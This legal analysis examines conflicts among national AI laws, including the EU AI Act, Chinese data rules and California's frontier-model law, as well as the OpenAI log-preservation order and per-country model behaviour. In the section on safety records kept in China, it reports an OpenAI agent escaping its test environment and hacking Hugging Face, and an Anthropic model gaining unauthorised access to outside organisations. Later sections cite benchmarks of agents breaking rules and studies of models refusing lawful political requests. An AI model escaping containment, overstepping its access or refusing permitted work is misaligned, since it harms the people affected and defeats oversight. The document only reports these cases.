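As of December 2026, the ordinary AI laws of different countries seem to create true conflicts only rarely, though a government can create one on purpose, as China did in the JD.com case. Most of these laws either forbid things or require paperwork, and a company can usually comply with two such laws at once. The serious conflicts are over records, such as a developer's safety files and its users' conversations.

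### Where each law applies

The EU AI Act has the widest stated reach. Under *Article 2*, it covers any provider that places an AI system or general-purpose model on the Union market, wherever the provider is based. It also covers providers and deployers (organisations that use AI systems in their work) outside the Union if "the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union".

That second rule can apply to a company with no European customers. Suppose a recruitment firm in Chicago uses an AI system to rank job applicants for an American client, and the client forwards the ranking to its Paris office, so that the output is used in the Union. *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope Part 2* (2024) points out that a recital, part of the law's explanatory preamble, describes the rule more narrowly, as covering output "intended to be used" there. The recital's wording would exclude the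 Chicago firm, but the article would still cover it, because a recital cannot override the text of an EU law. The output rule mentions only AI systems, so whether the Act applies to the developer of a general-purpose model usually depends on whether it has placed the model on the Union market.

The Chicago firm has little to do for now because many of the act's duties do not apply yet. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems. The postponed rules will apply to stand-alone systems, including those for hiring, from 2 December 2027, and to systems built into products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028.

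The rules for general-purpose models are already in force. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that since 2 August the European Commission has been able to demand information, obtain access to models for evaluation and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The newest bans, which start on 2 December 2026 according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content about people without their consent.

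China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, are narrower. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and exclude models that a company develops or uses but does not offer to that public. If a foreign service breaks Chinese rules, the internet regulator can have it blocked. A Chinese company that serves only Germans is outside these measures, though other Chinese laws still apply to it. China also amended its Cybersecurity Law in October 2025. CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2025), a translation from a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the most notable changes as new language about state support for AI.

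South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and uses a version of the effects test. It applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea, and it requires large foreign providers without a Korean office to appoint a local representative. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

California's frontier-model law took effect three weeks earlier. It covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it adds duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These definitions do not mention where the developer is or where it trained the model, so a court would have to decide whether the law reaches a developer in Seoul or Hangzhou.

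Some of these laws make allowances for overlapping rules, but mostly for domestic ones. Since the 2026 amendment, the Commission can limit some of the AI Act's high-risk duties where other EU legislation gives equivalent protection. California can let developers satisfy its incident-reporting duty by following a federal rule that is at least as strict. Neither provision covers an equivalent foreign rule. The closest Article 2 of the AI Act comes to comity is an exemption for foreign public authorities that use AI while cooperating with European police or courts, provided those authorities adequately protect fundamental rights.

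### Four kinds of overlap

Two national laws that apply to the same provider can relate to each other in four ways:

1. One permits what the other forbids.
2. Both demand the same thing, but to different degrees.
3. One commands what the other forbids, but the provider can treat each country's users separately.
4. One commands what the other forbids, and both apply to a single shared thing, such as a file or a set of weights.

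Only the last of these meets the *Hartford Fire* test. In the first two situations, a company can obey both laws by following the stricter one. In the third, it can follow each country's law within that country, but only if neither law covers the other country's users. An American order covering every user in the world would conflict with a French rule covering users in France, even if the provider knew which users were there.

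No court appears to have sorted AI laws this way. The table applies the scheme to seven real overlaps. Where neither law is American, a court would not apply *Hartford Fire*, so the last column shows only whether a company could obey both laws.

| Overlap | How the laws relate | Impossible to obey both? |
|---|---|---|
| EU ban on inferring workers' emotions; no such ban in South Korea's AI act | One permits what the other forbids | No |
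| EU copyright opt-outs; Japan's permission to train on protected works | One permits what the other forbids | No |
| Incident reports in the EU and California | Same demand, different degrees | No |
| Chinese limits on answers; US rules for government purchases | Opposed, but users are separable | No |
| EU demands for safety records; China's ban on giving data to foreign authorities | Opposed, about the same files | Yes, if China refuses approval |
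| California's incident reports; the same Chinese ban | Possibly opposed, about the same files | Only if several uncertain points go the developer's way |
| US order to keep ChatGPT logs; European right to erasure | Opposed, about the same logs | Depends on an unsettled exception |

### Permission against prohibition

Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. South Korea's act has no list of banned uses. A company in Seoul that sells software for judging the mood of call-centre workers must keep it out of the EU, but it can obey both laws because the Korean act does not require it to sell the software to Europeans.

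The same reasoning has much larger consequences when the prohibition concerns training. Japan's Copyright Act generally lets developers copy protected works for data analysis, including AI training. In the EU, copyright owners can opt out of such copying for commercial purposes, and the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting those opt-outs. According to one of the Act's recitals, this duty applies wherever the training takes place.

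A Tokyo developer that wants to offer its model in Europe may therefore have to train it without works that Japanese law would let it use. If the developer has only one model, its Japanese users also get a model trained on less data. There is still no true conflict, because Japan does not require anyone to train on those works. As in the Vermont example, the test takes no account of the effect on users abroad.

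Some companies follow foreign AI rules without any legal pressure. Euronews' *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (2026) describes research in which nearly half of the companies that cited the AI Act in their governance disclosures had no legal obligation to follow it.

### Two reports of the same accident

California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The EU's voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for these reports, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days.

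Suppose a developer that has signed the code loses control of a model, and the model disrupts a power grid and injures several people. The developer would have two days to inform Brussels and 15 days to inform California, or 24 hours to inform California if people were still at risk. Neither law is stricter in every case, and neither forbids the developer to meet the shorter deadline and send the other regulator the same facts.

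China, South Korea and the EU all require some form of label on AI-generated material, and a single image can carry a visible notice as well as several hidden marks.

### Chinese limits on a model's answers

China's measures require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. A chatbot that described the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square as a European textbook does would probably break these rules if the Chinese public could use it. European and American laws mostly just allow that description. A German newspaper may print it, for example, but no German law requires a chatbot to provide it.

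Other countries ban content too, but two bans rarely conflict. Germany makes it a crime to deny the Holocaust in public, and China forbids calls to overthrow the state. A provider can comply with both laws if its model refuses to do either. Two content laws conflict only if one requires an answer that the other forbids.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be accurate, so a provider might break European law if a model trained to please Chinese censors gave Germans a false account of an exiled activist in Berlin. The provider could still comply with both EU and Chinese law by having the model decline to discuss the activist.

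The US government has come closer to requiring particular answers. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet certain principles, including one that prioritizes historical accuracy. A provider that sold the same model to an American agency and to the Chinese public could face opposite demands about Tiananmen. But providers do not have to bid for federal contracts, and those that do can use different instructions and filters for the agency than they use in China. The order and the Chinese measures also apply to different users, American officials and the Chinese public.

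One Chinese duty is harder to confine to China. When a provider discovers unlawful output, the measures require it to stop the output and fix the problem, including by training the model further. If the provider serves everyone from the same weights, the extra training could also change the answers that Germans receive. This would be a true conflict only if Germany required the answers that the training removed. Otherwise, the provider would have given German users a worse model without breaking German law.

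### Safety records kept in China

China's Data Security Law of 2021 causes a more serious problem. Article 36 forbids organisations and individuals in China from giving data stored there to "any overseas judicial or law enforcement body" without official approval (China Daily, *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2021). Global Law Office (2021), a Chinese law firm, explains that earlier drafts covered only data that foreign authorities had requested, but the final version applies even without a request. The fine can reach 5 million yuan, or roughly €600,000, according to Clifford Chance's *PRC Data Security Law* (2021).

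The European Commission's AI Office sent AI developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, as Mätzler explains in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, and went to dozens of companies, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026).

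The EU AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about incidents from the summer, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes a further round of questions in November, including how many incidents had happened and where they had affected the EU.

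Legal experts dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents. One reason may be that Article 2 excludes testing before a model goes on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. But the dispute is about the reach of European law, and no American law appears to forbid the two companies from answering.

A Chinese developer could have more difficulty. Suppose a company in Hangzhou offers its model in Europe and keeps the logs of its cybersecurity tests on servers in China. The AI Office asks for the logs. The company faces a true conflict only if European law obliges it to answer, the AI Office is a "law enforcement body" under Chinese law, the company cannot answer without using data stored in China, and the Chinese authorities refuse approval.

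Mätzler notes that the AI Office titled its first letters "Simple request for information". In EU competition cases, a company can decline to answer a simple request without risking a fine. Under the AI Act, however, a company can be fined for failing to comply with a request for information, so the Hangzhou company could not safely ignore the letters. The Chinese term for law enforcement normally covers administrative regulators, such as the AI Office, as well as police.

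The best evidence on storage and approval comes from a dispute over subsidies, not AI, involving the Chinese scanner maker Nuctech. The European Commission demanded the emails of staff at Nuctech's European companies. The emails were on the parent company's servers in China, according to Conflict of Laws' *China's Countering Improper Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulation Blocked EU's Extraterritorial Data Acquisition* (2026). Nuctech argued before the EU's General Court that handing them over would break Chinese law.

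According to the law firm Freshfields, the court reasoned in a 2024 order that disclosure would break the Chinese provisions only if Nuctech lacked official approval, and the company had not claimed to have asked for it. Linklaters' *Data tug of war* adds that the court judged the Commission's demand solely under EU law. Even a proven conflict with Chinese law would therefore not have made the demand unlawful.

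At a hearing in April 2026, Nuctech told EU judges that officials had forced it to hand over information "under duress". Crofts (2026) reports in *EU court questions Nuctech's 'accessibility' of Chinese information in FSR raid* that the judges asked whether the company's own choices about its computer systems might undermine enforcement. A developer that moved its safety logs to China after an incident could expect a similar question.

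MLex's *China bars compliance with EU Nuctech probe, calls measures extraterritorial* (2026) reports that a month later the Chinese government prohibited any organisation or individual from complying with the EU measures. Any further disclosure that the Commission required would then break Chinese law, as in the JD.com case, so seeking approval became pointless. MOFCOM, China's commerce ministry, defended the prohibition by accusing the EU of abusing its subsidy rules to suppress Chinese companies. China does not seem to have issued a similar order about a request under the AI Act, so the Hangzhou company would still have to apply for approval before it could show a conflict.

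If approval never came, the company might compare penalties. The European maximum is at least €15 million, about 25 times the Chinese one. But the Chinese authorities have other ways to punish a company based in China, and they are paying attention to AI developers' data. Stan (2026), in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*, reports that a Chinese regulator is investigating the developers DeepSeek and Moonshot over data that may have reached Anthropic. Article 36 concerns foreign authorities, not foreign companies, so that investigation must rest on other rules.

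California's law could bring the same Chinese ban before a US court. If the Hangzhou company trained a model above the Californian threshold, then lost control of it and someone was injured as a result, the company would have 15 days to file a report. It could argue that Article 36 forbade filing without Chinese approval, which might take longer than 15 days.

That argument has several weak points. A court might find that California's law does not reach the company, in which case the conflict would not matter. The Office of Emergency Services, unlike the attorney general who enforces the law, may not count as a law enforcement body even in the broad Chinese sense. The report also needs only a short, plain description of the incident, which staff outside China might be able to write without using files stored there. Of the American AI rules discussed here, this one probably comes closest to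 producing a *Hartford Fire* conflict, but it would do so only in an unusual case.

### The order to keep ChatGPT conversations

The best-known conflict between American and European rules over an AI service arose in a copyright lawsuit and did not involve an AI law. The New York Times, eight regional newspapers and the Center for Investigative Reporting are suing OpenAI in federal court in New York. They say the company copied their articles to train its models and that people use ChatGPT to read the articles without paying. To test the second claim, the publishers wanted to examine users' conversations.

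OpenAI (2025) explained in a court filing that it erased data within 30 days if users deleted a conversation or an account, or chose a temporary chat. It generally kept data from its service for software developers for 30 days as well. In January 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order the "wholesale preservation" of conversations.

On 12 May the publishers wrote to Wang again, accusing OpenAI of deleting large amounts of data in response to events in the litigation. The next day, before OpenAI had replied, Wang ordered it to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete. OpenAI later denied the accusation under oath. Maatman, Donoho and Ryan note in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* that the order included data that users had asked OpenAI to delete or had a legal right to have erased.

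On 15 May, OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider. According to Kennedys' *OpenAI and the cross-border data dilemma* (2025), its motion cited the risk of breaking the GDPR and other foreign laws. Wang denied the motion the next day without analysing comity in detail, though she left OpenAI free to try again. She was concerned that people who used ChatGPT to get around a newspaper's paywall might be especially likely to delete their conversations, in which case a sample of the remaining logs would understate the problem.

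At a hearing on 27 May, Wang endorsed an OpenAI proposal for taking samples but left the order in place. OpenAI took its objection to the district judge, Sidney Stein, on 3 June. In that filing, OpenAI emphasised users' privacy but cited no European law and did not argue comity. It relied on American rules under which an order to preserve evidence should serve a useful purpose and be proportionate to the case. OpenAI pointed out that it already had tens of billions of conversations to sample. It also argued that the publishers had implicitly conceded that at least 99.994 percent of the data they wanted it to preserve was irrelevant to their claims. Stein rejected the objection later in June.

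On 9 October Wang approved an agreement ending OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs as of 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those of requests from the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The publishers also obtained continued preservation for certain accounts, which an appendix identified by internet domain.

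OpenAI may never have faced a true conflict. Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to have their data erased, except data that a company needs for legal claims. Kennedys notes that European regulators have not settled whether this exception covers claims in foreign courts. If it does, European law allowed OpenAI to keep the logs, and the company could obey both legal systems. Otherwise, it had to both delete and keep the same conversation with, for example, a user in Lyon.

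Kennedys also argues that OpenAI may have breached Article 48 of the GDPR, which limits the effect of foreign court orders unless an international agreement supports them. That argument seems weaker, because Article 48 refers to orders to transfer or disclose data, and Wang's order of 13 May only required OpenAI to keep the logs.

In June 2025 Kennedys saw "no viable path to reconcile these obligations". The October agreement reconciled them by excluding European requests from the American duty. OpenAI could presumably have identified most of those requests in May, but that would not have helped, because the order then covered users everywhere. The order had been in force for four and a half months when the continuing duty ended.

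### Why evidence disputes follow different rules

Wang did not apply the *Hartford Fire* test, and a fuller comity analysis should not have used it either, because nobody doubted that American procedure governed an American lawsuit against OpenAI. The court had to decide how much evidence to secure when foreign law might forbid it, a question the Supreme Court had considered in *Aérospatiale*.

The *Aérospatiale* Court declined to set a fixed rule and told judges to examine the facts of each case. It pointed to five factors from a draft of the Restatement (Third):

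- how important the requested information is to the case
- how specific the request is
- whether the information originated in the United States
- whether the party can get the information in another way
- whether refusing the request would harm important American interests more than granting it would harm those of the country where the information is

Courts in New York also consider how much hardship compliance would cause and whether the party resisting the request is acting in good faith.

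Most of these factors would have favoured leaving European conversations out of the order from the start. The order was far from specific, since it covered all output logs. European users' requests originated abroad. The publishers could sample tens of billions of other conversations, and they had offered no evidence that Europeans were more likely than Americans to delete signs of infringement. The EU treats the protection of personal data as a fundamental right, whereas the American interest was complete evidence in one copyright dispute.

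The publishers could have answered that keeping data is less intrusive than handing it over, and that nobody can recover a conversation once OpenAI has erased it. Those are good reasons to preserve data for a few weeks while the parties work out what they need, but weaker reasons for an order with no end date, because a user's right to erasure means little if a court can suspend it indefinitely.

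A conflict with foreign law also matters differently in evidence disputes. Under *Hartford Fire*, OpenAI might have lost the comity argument at once because of the uncertainty about the GDPR's exception for legal claims. Judges in evidence disputes often start by asking whether foreign law forbids compliance, but they can weigh a foreign interest even if the answer is uncertain. A party that proves a conflict can still lose if the evidence is important enough, as the Chinese banks did in *In re Sealed Case*.

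Maatman and colleagues conclude from the OpenAI orders that courts will not accept a conflict with privacy law as a sufficient excuse for deleting relevant data. That is sensible advice for a company facing an American lawsuit. But the orders are weak authority on comity, because Wang never analysed the European interest in detail and OpenAI did not raise that interest in the objection it filed with Stein.

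The difference between the two tests could determine what happens to a Chinese developer's safety records. If injured Americans sued the Hangzhou company and asked for its test logs, the judge would weigh the *Aérospatiale* factors and could order a narrower disclosure. If a US statute required the company to file the same logs with a regulator, the company would have to ask the court not to apply the statute, and would probably need to prove a true conflict first. In either case, Article 36 would forbid the company to hand over the logs without China's approval.

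## Whether one learned model can obey different rules in different countries

If one country requires an answer that another forbids, a provider can obey both laws by treating each country's users separately. This mostly means sorting files when the law concerns stored conversations, but for answers the provider has to work out where each user is and then get a model that learned its behaviour from examples to follow the right rule.

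Providers have five ways to apply different rules in different countries. They can check users' locations, give the model different instructions, or filter questions and answers, all without changing the weights. They can also change the weights, either by fine-tuning a copy of the model for one country or by training a separate model from scratch.

### Finding the user

A location check only selects which country's rule the model should follow, and a mistake can lead the model to apply the wrong one. Estimating location from an internet address or account details costs almost nothing, but a virtual private network can make someone in Lyon appear to be in Montreal, and a billing address doesn't show where a traveller is today. Asking for identity documents would catch some of these errors, but users would lose privacy and some would leave.

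Companies already rely on such checks. In January 2026, after a global backlash over sexualised images made with the model Grok, the social network X announced that it would block pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal", according to DW. X also said that only paying subscribers could edit images, but The Washington Times (2026) found that free users still could. This finding did not test the geoblock, but a regulator would be unwise to treat an announcement as proof that a restriction works.

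A user's location is harder to determine when a provider sells access to other companies. If a person in Hanoi uses an app whose servers are in Virginia, the provider may see only a request from Virginia. The provider then relies on the app's developer to pass on the user's location or to apply Vietnamese rules.

When a model has no information about location, the language of the question can determine which country's law it describes. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (Wang and Suresh, 2026) tested seven American and Chinese models with 60 short prompts, in English and Mandarin, on matters such as unemployment insurance. The prompts named no country. When told to give a single answer, the models used US rules in 74.5 percent of English answers and Chinese rules in 53.3 percent of Mandarin ones. Without that instruction, they more often compared countries or stayed general,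 but all seven still leaned toward US rules in English and Chinese rules in Mandarin.

A Mandarin-speaking student in Toronto could therefore get an explanation of Chinese employment law. The prompts were bare phrases, and real users often mention where they live, so such mistakes are probably less common in practice. But a provider that used language to choose between national rules would apply the wrong country's rules to people like this student.

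### Telling the model which rule applies

Once the software has a location, it can add the local rule to the model's instructions. A provider can change these instructions within minutes, with little expense beyond processing some extra text. They can also make the model give an answer it would otherwise leave out, if it is capable of giving it. But an instruction only makes the desired answer more likely and does not guarantee it.

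Some of the most recent measurements come from tests of agents, models that carry out tasks using software tools. These tests concern workplace rules, so they are only a rough guide to how well a chatbot would follow a national law. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) found that twelve models broke rules in 4.7 percent of cases on average when the user stated the rule, and in 32.2 percent when the rule was in a document. Six of the models broke document rules at least half the time, while the other six did so in 0.5 to 6.2 percent of cases. When the test called for persistence, the averages rose to 8.5 percent for rules the user stated and 43.6 percent for rules in a document.

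*An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) found worse results. Of 2,304 runs, 40 percent contained a violation, and even the four best models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, broke a rule in 22 to 24 percent of their runs. Claude Sonnet 5 did worse than the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a provider that has tested its national instructions on one model would need to test them again on the next.

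A model also needs the facts that a rule depends on. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), the models did not have some of the information that determined whether an action was allowed. Adding the policy to their instructions cut violations from 95.3 to 40.7 percent of 300 risky cases, ranging from 25 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 85 percent for GPT-5.4 nano. Similarly, a model with clear instructions on what French law allows for children may still fail because it lacks the user's age.

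Telling a model where the user is can also change unrelated answers. Col and Chan (2026), in *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models*, gave five models requests that had nothing to do with geography, such as writing a metaphor about time. With no location in the instructions, the models almost never mentioned the country being tested. When the instructions named the user's country, it appeared in 3.8 percent of answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 21.6 percent from the small model Llama 3.1-8B. A mention of Kiribati in a metaphor is harmless, but a provider that named the country only to apply one of its rules would also have changed answers that the rule did not cover.

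### Filtering questions and answers

A filter can enforce a ban by blocking the forbidden answer, but it is nearly useless when a law requires an answer, because it cannot supply one that the model left out. Blocking too much can also violate a law that requires an answer.

Traditional filters learn from thousands of labelled examples, so when a law changes, the provider has to collect new examples and train the filter again. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a newer kind that reads a written policy along with the content it checks. A provider could give it the French policy for French users and replace the text when the law changes. However, this kind of filter needs a lot of computing. OpenAI reports that safety reasoning of this kind took up to 16 percent of all computing in some of its launches, even though smaller, faster filters first select the content that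 needs closer review.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) tested the filters on several policies at once and counted a result as correct only if every label was right. The two released filters scored 46.3 and 43.6 percent, and OpenAI's internal version scored 52.2 percent. These scores are a poor guide to how often a filter errs on a single rule. A filter that judged each of ten policies correctly 93 percent of the time, with independent errors, would get all ten right only about 48 percent of the time. The scores are more relevant to a provider that must apply many rules to the same answer. OpenAI also found that filters trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better than these.

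Local usage causes further mistakes. *TWGuard* (2026) gives the example of *xífù*, a Chinese word that commonly means "daughter-in-law" in Taiwan but often means "wife" in other Mandarin-speaking places. Its developers built a filter for Taiwan because they found that multilingual filters didn't handle such differences well enough. A small country with its own usage may need the same work but have fewer paying users to cover the cost.

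### A separate copy for each country

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. It changes the weights of one copy, so it can alter behavior that instructions do not reliably override. Albergotti (2026) reported in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* that OpenAI was working on a version of ChatGPT for the government of the United Arab Emirates, tuned to the local language, political outlook and speech restrictions. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's UAE deal with G42 shows AI models are cultural products*, OpenAI chose fine-tuning over retraining to save money, and the global ChatGPT would stay available in the country, adapted to its laws.

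The savings shrink as the number of countries grows. A provider with thirty national copies has to store, test and update all thirty, and repeat the fine-tuning whenever it replaces the underlying model. Fine-tuning can also fail. When Col and Chan tried to train two models to stop inserting the user's country, one barely changed and the other inserted it more often. That was one attempt on small models, but it shows why a provider has to measure the result.

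OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, says that localization may not override the company's more important principles, except where the law requires it. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) adds that a local version of ChatGPT may change tone or language but not the substance or balance of facts, and that it will tell users what type of information it has left out for legal reasons. If a government forbade that notice, there would be no true conflict, because OpenAI could drop its policy without breaking any law.

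Training a separate model from the start is the most expensive method, since it repeats much of the original work, but it is the only one that guarantees that particular data never influenced the weights. It does not guarantee good behaviour, because the second model also learns from examples and will make mistakes. If both models are available online, the provider still has to send each user to the right one.

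### How answers already differ by country

Models already treat countries differently, though often in a way that does not match the law. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked models for help with peaceful, lawful political activities, changing only the place names and the word for the government. Four Chinese-developed models refused 86.1 percent of the English requests when the activity was in China and 24.0 percent when it was in another country. Kimi, for example, helped to organise a petition in a Canadian city but not the same petition in China. The gap was smaller for American models, which refused 22.9 percent of requests about China and none about the other country.

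In Chinese, the gap for the Chinese-developed models was much smaller, partly because they more often avoided the question without openly refusing. Such evasions, which an auditor counting only refusals would miss, made up 23 percent of their political answers in Chinese and about 2 percent in English.

*Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, published in July 2026 by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, reported a similar result. It tested ten models with requests for flyers and poems criticising governments. The models refused 34 percent of requests about countries that restrict speech and 14 percent of those about permissive countries, although the requests came from Australia. Gemini 3 Pro declined to make a flyer against the King of Thailand and cited Thai law on insulting the monarchy.

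These refusals depended on which country the request was about, whereas national laws usually depend on where the user or the provider is. Thai law normally applies to a person in Bangkok who asks about Australia, but not to someone in Australia who asks about Thailand. The models had evidently learned to distinguish countries as topics, which does not help a provider that needs to distinguish users by location. Neither study could establish why the models behaved this way, so the results are not evidence that governments ordered it.

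*Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) reached the opposite conclusion, that a model that often refuses requests for one country also does so for others. It tested older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 8B. Liu and colleagues' design seems better suited to the question because their requests were identical except for the country, but given the disagreement, we shouldn't assume that every model's refusals vary by country.

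European sanctions on Russian media show how a regional rule can fail to affect a model's answers. The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026) reports that an investigation by Reporters Without Borders found that most chatbots give users access to material from sanctioned Russian state outlets. Euronews (2026) reports another test, of five models, in which 16.6 percent of responses used material from a sanctioned outlet in a way that could serve propaganda. The researchers based their questions on the outlet's own stories, so ordinary users presumably see less of this material. It is also unclear whether a chatbot breaks the sanctions by quoting a sanctioned outlet. But if providers do filter this material in Europe, the filters do not work very well.

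Compliance also has to be tested against local rules. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), a joint exercise by AI safety institutes, testers judged Cantonese answers by the situation of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One request meant as an example of misuse involved T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, whose Canadian copyright had expired in 2016. A model that helped with it would have failed the original test without doing anything wrong in Canada.

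### 149,000 breaches a day

An invented case illustrates the effect of combining these errors. Country A requires a chatbot to name the antidote when someone asks about an opioid overdose. Country B lets only doctors and pharmacists name prescription drugs, so it forbids the same answer. People in each country ask the question 10 million times a day, and one provider serves them all with the same model weights.

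Suppose the provider's software confuses the two countries 1 percent of the time, and the model fails to follow the rule it is given 0.5 percent of the time. The second figure is optimistic, since it matches the lowest failure rate for document rules in Unfinished-Bench.

The provider can break A's law in two ways. It can place the user in B and then successfully withhold the antidote's name, or it can place the user correctly and have the model fail to give the name. If the two kinds of error are independent, the chance of a breach is:

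0.01 × 0.995 + 0.99 × 0.005 = 0.0149

That is 1.49 percent, or 149,000 breaches a day in A, and the same calculation gives 149,000 in B. If A's law stood alone, the provider could give everyone the same instruction and would break the law 50,000 times a day. B's law therefore adds 99,000 breaches a day in A.

The provider has some choice about where the errors fall. Suppose its 1 percent error comes entirely from doubtful requests, which make up 2 percent of requests in each country, and the software guesses correctly on half of them. If the provider treats all doubtful requests as coming from B, it misplaces no users in B but 2 percent of those in A.

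| How the provider treats location | Daily breaches in A | Daily breaches in B |
|---|---|---|
| Only that country's law exists | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Both laws exist and 1 percent of locations are wrong | 149,000 | 149,000 |
| The provider treats every doubtful request as coming from B | 248,000 | 50,000 |
| Both laws exist and 0.5 percent of locations are wrong | 99,500 | 99,500 |

Treating doubtful users as if they were in B leaves the total at 298,000 but moves 99,000 breaches from B to A. A provider would be tempted to do this if B's fines were larger. The London reinsurers faced nothing similar, because they knew which clients were American.

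### Whether an error rate can amount to a conflict

Whether the provider complies despite 149,000 errors a day depends on what the law demands. If A's law tolerates no errors, the provider cannot comply, but that would be true even if B's law did not exist, since the model would still fail 50,000 times a day. The two laws therefore do not conflict merely because A's is impossible to obey.

The provider could fairly argue for a smaller penalty because B's law has nearly tripled its breaches, and perhaps its fines. But extra difficulty alone does not satisfy the *Hartford Fire* test.

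Many laws require less than perfection. The GDPR, for example, requires companies to take "every reasonable step" to correct or erase inaccurate personal data. If A's law required only reasonable care, a provider with a good location check and a well-tested model might comply despite the 149,000 wrong answers. It could probably show the same care in B, so there would again be no true conflict.

A numerical limit could produce a different result. Suppose A and B each allow an error rate of 1 percent, or 100,000 breaches a day. The provider can obey either law alone, with an error rate of 0.5 percent. When both are in force, it exceeds at least one limit however it treats the doubtful requests. If A were the United States, the provider would have a serious argument that it could not comply with both laws, because it could obey U.S. law if the foreign law did not exist.

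A judge would still want to know whether the provider could reduce its errors. As the table shows, halving the location error would bring it just under both limits. The provider might do that by asking users where they are when their location is uncertain, or by requiring a verified address. If these measures were cheap, the provider could have complied but failed to. If they cost more than the service earned, it would probably argue that compliance was "otherwise impossible". In *Hartford Fire*, the Court did not specify how expensive compliance must become before a court should call it impossible.

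Human organisations make mistakes too, and a London clerk sometimes posting the wrong form would not put American and British insurance law in conflict. But a reinsurer could have a lawyer check each contract before sending it. A provider cannot have a person read 20 million answers a day, and an automatic check adds errors of its own. Some failures are therefore unavoidable in large services, and legislators who write a rule for them are choosing a tolerable failure rate even if the text does not mention one.

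### Rules about the weights themselves

Some rules apply to the model itself and not to what it tells a particular user. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, argue for regulating the uses of general-purpose models instead of the models themselves, because the same model can write children's stories and screen job applicants. Regulators who target the model tend to rely on technical properties, such as its size or the computing power used to build it, which are easy to measure but often poor indicators of harm.

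Their advice would reduce conflicts between countries, although it wasn't written for that purpose, because a provider can vary the permitted uses by country much more easily than the weights. It would not suit every danger, since a rule about approved uses offers little protection against someone who can download a model and remove its filters.

The clearest conflict over weights would be if one country ordered a company to destroy a model and another ordered the company to keep it. Regulators do order companies to destroy models. In 2021, for example, the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete the face-recognition models it had developed with users' photos.

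Suppose a French regulator finds that a company trained a model on stolen medical records and orders it to destroy every copy in the world. A US statute requires the company to keep one copy of each model for five years so that investigators can examine it after an accident. Keeping the last copy, even locked in a vault, would break the French order, and deleting it would break the US statute, so this is a true conflict. Location checks and filters would not resolve it, because neither rule depends on who is using the model. It also makes no difference that the model learned its behaviour, since both rules concern a file. If the French order covered only copies in France, the company could obey both rules by deleting those and keeping one in Virginia.

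The learned behaviour matters if the order extends to anything the company derived from the model. Fine-tuned copies contain most of the original's weights in slightly altered form. A smaller model trained on the original's answers shares none of its files but may have learned some of the same information. Before looking for a conflict, a court would have to decide which of these the French order requires the company to destroy.

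Limits on training data seldom create a true conflict, as the Japanese copyright example showed, but a requirement to use the restricted data could. For example, one country might allow a model in its schools only if the developer trained it on the national archive, while another bans any model trained on that archive because it contains private letters from living people. No single model could satisfy both rules, but the company could comply by building two, which raises the question of whether a court may expect it to build the second.

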